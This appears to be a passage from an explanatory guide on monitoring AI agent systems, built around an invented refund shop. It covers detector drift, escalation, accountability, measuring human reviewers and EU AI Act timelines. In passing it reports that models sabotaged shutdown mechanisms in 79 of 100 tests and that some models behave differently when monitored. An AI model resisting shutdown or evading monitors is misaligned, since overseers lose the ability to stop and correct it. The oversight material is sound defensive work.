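A detector trained on one system may fail after a small change. When Solomon and colleagues added a weather tool to their trip planner without retraining LumiMAS, false alarms rose from 25% to 89% of harmless runs. Rewording one agent's description raised them only to 27%. If giving the shop's order-lookup agent a parcel-tracking tool also raised the rate to 89%, the shop would get nearly 1,800 false alarms a day.

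The best detector can change when a system moves to another platform. When the original trip planner received malicious requests, LumiMAS's combined detector was right about 80% of the time and the GPT-4o judge about 71%. On a version built with different agent software, LumiMAS was right 73% of the time and the judge 94%.

A change outside the agent can also weaken a detector. Naagarajan and Streif replaced the model that played the customer but kept the agent the same. On their ranking measure, a detector that compared the text of each run with successful runs fell from 81% to 55%, which is close to guessing. A detector that used the agent's internal activity stayed at about 80%, but it still needs a new baseline for each kind of task and each agent.

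How often structural alarms go off can depend on how a system divides its work. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (2026) looked for one pattern of overlapping access to shared data in three workloads. The pattern appeared in from 1% to 100% of sessions, and the structure of the workload explained most of the difference. An operator who copied an alert limit from one of these workloads to another could get constant alarms or almost none.

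Retraining takes little computing time: LumiMAS's combined detector trained in about 68 minutes on an ordinary processor. Collecting enough normal runs of the changed system is harder. The shop handles 2,000 refunds a day, about as many as Solomon and colleagues used for one application, but some of those refunds go wrong. Naagarajan and Streif found that their detector remained useful when about 30% of its supposedly normal runs were failures, but it used internal activity, which the shop probably can't record.

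### Which signals add information

An ablation removes one signal from a detector and measures what changes. LumiMAS's published results allow this comparison, averaged over the seven faults:

| Signals used | Average accuracy | Average false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Execution measurements only | 71% | 38% |
| Text only | 77% | 25% |
| Both, combined after compression | 75% | 27% |
| Both, combined before compression | 79% | 23% |

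When Solomon and colleagues added execution measurements to the text, the detector did slightly worse if they combined the two after compression and slightly better if they combined them before. The difference comes mainly from the false database entries, where execution measurements were almost useless. They helped with hallucinations, so a signal's value depends on the fault and on how the detector uses it.

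Naagarajan and Streif found only a small gain from combining signals. Internal activity alone reached 79% on their ranking measure, and adding tool errors and text raised this to 81%. When they removed the part of each score that run length could explain, internal activity fell to 68% and text to 54%, so the text detector added little beyond length. When they kept only failures without any tool error, internal activity reached just 62%.

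Pathak and colleagues ranked their features by influence, and latency ranked below the number of tools and steps. Such a ranking shows which features a detector relied on, but not how much worse it would perform without any one of them. Their labelling rule also favoured counts of tools and steps.

All of these signals are weaker if an agent can influence its own records. If the agents can't edit the records, the shop can start with a count of steps, then add latency, text and a judge model one at a time. It should test each version on the same reviewed refunds at the same false-alarm rate, and keep a signal only if it catches failures that the others miss.

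## What should happen after an alert, and who is responsible?

An alert helps only if somebody knows what to do with it. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) reports on three workshops that the US standards agency NIST held in 2025. One participant complained that it was unclear what the plan was after a monitor found an anomaly. The invented refund shop needs that plan before its first alert, because it handles about 83 refunds an hour and a slow response affects many customers.

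### Matching the response to the alert

The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (version 1.5, 20 May 2026) is advice from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) for companies that use agents. It describes three kinds of alert. A fixed rule can trigger an alert when an agent attempts unauthorised access or repeats a tool call too often. A statistical method can flag unusual behaviour, and an agent can watch other agents and flag inconsistencies.

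IMDA advises organisations to decide in advance how strongly to intervene for each kind of alert. A low-priority alert can wait for a scheduled review, while a higher-priority one may halt the agent until a person has looked at it. A catastrophic malfunction may require shutting the agent down and switching to a fallback.

Researchers at UC Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity recommend a useful intermediate step in their *Agentic AI Risk-Management Standards Profile* of February 2026. According to PPC Land (2026), a marketing news site, they suggest taking away particular permissions while the agent continues its other work. The shop could combine the two sets of advice like this:

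| Response | Example of a trigger | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Later review | The policy agent reads the rules three times for one refund | Nothing, until an engineer reads the trace the next day |
| Restricted permissions | A large refund goes out without approval | The payment tool blocks refunds above 200 euros, and smaller ones continue |
| Temporary halt | Payments stop reaching the checker | All payments wait until a person has found the cause |
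| Termination with a fallback | Payments go to accounts that don't belong to customers | All five agents stop, and staff handle refunds by hand |

The response should also depend on how reliable the alert is. Software can confirm from the records that an approval is missing, so it can block further large payments immediately. The drift detector described earlier produces 9 true alerts and about 100 false ones a day. If each alert halted the payment agent for the ten minutes a check takes, the agent would be idle for about 18 hours a day. Holding only the flagged refund would delay about 109 customers by ten minutes each, which is much easier to justify.

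The shop also needs to plan its fallback. If a refund takes ten minutes by hand, one person can handle six an hour, and the shop would need 14 people to keep up with its agents. With three people, it would fall behind by 65 refunds an hour, so it should decide beforehand which customers to serve first. IMDA warns that staff may forget how to do a job by hand once agents have taken it over. AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, says in its guidance that companies often write emergency instructions and contact lists once and never update them. The shop can reduce both problems by having staff process a few refunds by hand every week, using the emergency instructions.

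### Actions that can't wait for a person

In the earlier example of refund R-4711, the payment agent sent the money in seven seconds, so a person who reads an alert a minute later can't prevent the payment. Partnership on AI recommends real-time failure detection for such cases. Automated monitoring watches the agent as it acts, and halts it or calls in a person when something looks wrong.

How much of this an agent needs depends on the stakes, whether its actions are reversible, and its affordances. Partnership on AI's examples of irreversible actions include financial transactions and sending a message, so the shop should check the planner's "Refund sent" before it goes to the customer. The order-lookup agent can only read data, but some of that data is personal, which Partnership on AI counts as high stakes. Memory that lasts between sessions also increases the need for monitoring, because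 failures can build up less visibly.

No single check catches every failure, so Partnership on AI recommends placing checks before an action, during it and across several steps. At the shop, the payment tool checks for approval before a payment, and software can compare the recipient with the customer's account while the payment is in progress. The running total for each order covers several steps.

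Partnership on AI warns that monitoring can cost about as much as running the agents, and that a badly calibrated monitor may overwhelm its operators or miss critical failures. The criteria help the shop decide where to spend money on monitoring, but they don't determine how strong the evidence must be before a monitor stops an agent. Halting an agent that handles refunds is fairly safe, because a customer can usually wait an hour. Halting one in a hospital could do more harm, since it might be the agent that passes on test results.

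### Why stopping the payment agent isn't enough

In the food-mixer example, the policy agent weakened the approval requirement to "usual approval applies". The payment agent then sent 240 euros without approval, and the system added a voucher that the customer wasn't owed. Suppose a monitor detects the missing approval a minute later and stops the payment agent.

The remaining steps no longer depend on the payment agent. The payment company still carries out the instruction, and the customer can still spend the voucher. The checker confirms "240 euros paid as instructed", and the planner tells the customer that everything is settled.

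New requests also keep arriving, so after an hour about 83 refund instructions are waiting for the payment agent, including roughly four for large refunds with the same weak wording. An engineer who restarts the agent without correcting the policy agent's messages may release all four payments within minutes. The queue could also contain duplicate refunds if the planner treats the payment agent's lack of response as a failure and resends the work.

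The response therefore has to cover the task and everything that relied on the faulty message:

1. Software blocks payments above 200 euros at the payment tool, which the agents can't change, and freezes all further work on the food-mixer refund.
2. An engineer follows the trace forward from the weakened message. She marks the payment, the voucher, the checker's confirmation and the message to the customer as unverified.
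3. She searches for the same wording in other large refunds, both paid and waiting.
4. She corrects the message format and replays the waiting refunds with payments switched off. The head of payments lifts the block once the approval requirement reaches the payment agent intact.

A person also has to decide what to do for the customer. The shop owed her 240 euros, so taking back the refund would be a mistake. If a reviewer now approves the payment, the task record should mark the approval as late and show when it was actually given. The shop could cancel the voucher, but may prefer to honour it if the customer has already received it.

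AWS warns that companies often build recovery procedures for each component but never test them together, so they discover cascading failures only during a real incident. The shop can rehearse the four steps in the copy of its system, with several refunds in progress at once.

### Shutdowns and their critics

According to PPC Land, the Berkeley profile recommends automatic emergency shutdowns when an agent reaches systems or data outside its authorised scope, or when it crosses a risk threshold. The shutdown can be partial or complete, depending on severity, and manual shutdown should remain available as a last resort. The organisation should investigate the cause and decide what to fix before anyone restarts the agent.

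Stanford Law School's *Kill Switches Don’t Work If the Agent Writes the Policy*, published in March 2026, argues that such controls assume the condition they are supposed to secure. The profile suggests calling in a person after a certain time without supervision or a certain number of calls to other software, but the article argues that an agent may already have made the decisions that matter by then. Shutdown can also fail, because an agent may treat it as an obstacle to its goal. The profile cites evidence that models sabotaged shutdown mechanisms in 79 of 100 tests. Stopping an agent that has delegated work also does not stop the agents doing that work.

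The last point fits the food-mixer refund well. The objection to late checkpoints is also sound, since a review after the fifteenth model call might come after the payment. The article instead recommends approval before any sensitive action, as the shop's rule requires. But it overstates how much this differs from the profile, which, according to PPC Land, also recommends checking agents' plans before they act and requiring human approval for external communication.

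The article also promotes its author's own catalogue of 48 controls as the solution but presents no test of whether they work better. The catalogue includes a kill switch, and an agent that can sabotage one kill switch might sabotage another. Whichever list a company follows, the stop mechanism is safest outside the agents' reach. For example, the shop can withdraw the payment agent's login at the payment company, which works whether or not the agent cooperates.

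Monitoring is still necessary when every sensitive action requires approval. Srikumar and Nguyen argue that constraints alone work only for failures that somebody has predicted, in reply to the argument that companies should constrain agents instead of monitoring them. An approval check on payments would have stopped the 240-euro payment, but it would have stopped the voucher only if someone had thought to include vouchers.

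### Who acts, and who answers for the result

Several people at the shop could respond to the missing approval, so each may leave it to someone else. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI's on-call staff had heard about the agents' message board, but the leaders responsible for incident response had not yet.

The Berkeley profile recommends three levels of oversight, according to PPC Land. Automated monitoring covers routine actions, people review anomalies and high-stakes decisions, and a senior committee handles the most critical cases. A small business hardly needs a committee, but it does need a rule for when the person on call must wake the head of payments.

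IMDA describes how an organisation might divide the work. Leaders define what agents may be used for and how staff should escalate problems. Product teams build, test and monitor the system, security teams set protections and respond to attacks, and users follow the rules and report faults. Rao and colleagues sort monitoring into six categories, which the shop can use to check that someone is responsible for every kind of alert.

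| Category | What the monitor looks for | Example at the shop | Who acts first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Whether the system still works as intended | A fall in verified completion | Engineer |
| Operational | Whether the service stays consistent | A growing queue for the policy agent | Engineer on call |
| Human factors | How people and the system work together | Reviewers who approve everything | Head of payments |
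| Security | Attacks and misuse | A customer's message that contains hidden instructions | Security specialist |
| Compliance | Whether the system follows laws and rules | A large refund without approval | Head of payments |
| Large-scale impacts | Wider effects on people | Wrong refusals that mostly affect one group of customers | Shop manager |

The first person to respond to an alert needs the authority to stop payments without asking permission. That person's bonus shouldn't depend on the completion rate, because stopping payments lowers that rate immediately. IMDA advises refusing an action by default if nobody can be reached to approve it.

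Some of the work after an alert falls to outside providers, and IMDA recommends contracts with them that set out each party's obligations. The shop's contract with the payment company could state how quickly the company will try to stop a mistaken transfer, and whom to call at night. The shop is still accountable to the customer, who did not choose the payment company or the model provider.

There is no wider agreement on these matters. Workshop participants asked who should monitor AI systems, who should remedy incidents, and who can act on a finding. They also lacked trusted standards for monitoring tools and reliable correct answers to check a live system against. Logs from distributed systems were hard to combine, and companies had little incentive to share incidents that might embarrass them. Some models may also behave differently when they detect monitoring.

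Rao and colleagues collected these problems from anonymous statements and 87 papers but did not measure how common each one is. The papers date from June 2025 or earlier, so some gaps may have narrowed since.

### Measuring the reviewers

Human approval protects the shop only if the reviewers check what they approve. Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, argue that agents require more than a human in the loop. They describe three separate oversight practices: auditing agents afterwards, monitoring them in real time and steering them.

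IMDA suggests measuring the override rate, which is how often reviewers reject or change what an agent proposes. A low rate may mean that reviewers approve requests without reading them, or that the agents' proposals are good. If the shop's reviewer overrides 2 of the day's 100 large refunds, the shop can't tell from the 2% rate which explanation is right.

Planted test cases can show how many wrong requests the reviewer catches. Each month, the shop adds 20 wrong requests to about 3,000 real ones. Some have the wrong amount or recipient, and others are for an order that the shop has already refunded. The payment tool blocks these requests even if the reviewer approves them. If she catches 18 of the 20, her detection rate is 90%, and a 2% override rate suggests that about 2.2% of real requests are wrong. If she catches only 4, the same override rate suggests that 10% are wrong and that most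 of them get through.

This estimate assumes that she never rejects a correct request, and it is rough because it rests on only 20 cases. With 18 caught, the true detection rate could plausibly be from 68% to 99%. That is precise enough to identify a reviewer who has stopped reading, but not to rank two careful ones. The shop should tell its reviewers that it uses planted cases, without revealing which ones they are.

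Response times are another clue, and IMDA notes that a short one may indicate fatigue or automation bias, the tendency to accept what an automated system proposes. The clock should start when the reviewer opens the request, so that it excludes time spent in the queue. An approval after eight seconds is worrying if the reviewer needs to compare three records, but reasonable if the screen shows all three side by side. The shop's staffing also affects response times, since a single reviewer with 100 requests in an eight-hour day has less than five minutes for each, even without breaks.

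IMDA also suggests looking for reviewers whose decisions differ sharply from the norm. Suppose three reviewers share the 100 requests and normally override 5%. Each handles about 33 a day, so even a careful reviewer will have no overrides on roughly one day in five or six. The shop should compare reviewers over a month and on the same types of request. It shouldn't set a target for overrides, because reviewers could meet it by rejecting correct refunds.

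Alert fatigue sets in when people receive so many alerts, most of them false, that they stop paying attention. Only nine of the drift detector's 109 daily alerts indicate real problems, so a reviewer who dismissed every alert unread would be right 92% of the time but miss all nine problems. Srikumar and Nguyen report that security analysts receive thousands of alerts a day and that 71% of people working in security operations centres experience burnout.

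Better thresholds reduce the number of alerts, and better design can reduce the number of approvals. CodeBuddy, a Tencent coding agent in one of IMDA's case studies, can read files without asking but needs approval to change them. It also asks again before running a suspicious-looking command, even if the user has approved similar ones before. IMDA recommends short requests that make the risk clear, instead of long logs, and suggests requiring a written reason for high-risk decisions. At the shop, the request for the food mixer could show the price, the return date, the amount and the recipient, followed by a box for the reviewer's reason.

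### What the law requires

Of these texts, only the EU AI Act is law. Its main monitoring duties apply to high-risk systems. These include AI used in employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, and AI built into certain regulated products, such as medical devices and machinery. Refunds fall outside these categories, so the duties probably wouldn't apply to the shop unless it also used its agents for something like credit checks.

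The Act, as the EU adopted it in 2024, requires high-risk systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Providers, which develop the systems, and deployers, which use them, must generally keep the logs under their control for at least six months. The design must allow people to oversee the system effectively, including by understanding its limits, overriding its output and interrupting it with a stop button or similar control. Deployers must assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

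After the sale, providers must continue to collect and analyse data on how the system performs, including, where relevant, how it interacts with other AI systems. This could matter when agents from different companies work together. A deployer that has reason to think a system poses a risk must inform the provider and the authorities and suspend its use. Providers must report serious incidents, usually within 15 days of learning of them.

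These duties do not apply yet. The AI Omnibus, an amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026, moved the start date for stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to National Law Review. For systems built into regulated products, the start date is now 2 August 2028, according to Leaseurope, a leasing trade association.

| Text | Status | Numerical alert thresholds |
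|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Law for high-risk systems, from the revised dates | None; it sets time limits for logs and incident reports |
| IMDA's framework | Voluntary | Leaves them to each organisation |
| Rao and colleagues' report for NIST | Voluntary; a survey of problems | Lists baselines and thresholds as a gap |
| Berkeley profile | Voluntary | Suggests what to count, such as calls or time without supervision |
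| Partnership on AI's criteria | Voluntary | None; the criteria are qualitative |

The Berkeley profile's measures are recommendations, because a university research centre can't impose duties on companies, although PPC Land writes that the profile "mandates" several of them. A customer could make them binding on a particular company by writing them into a contract.

The lack of official numbers is reasonable, given the problems with universal cut-offs, but it means the shop can't defend a threshold by pointing to a rule. When it sets a threshold, it should record the reasons, the expected number of alerts and the name of the person who accepted the remaining risk.
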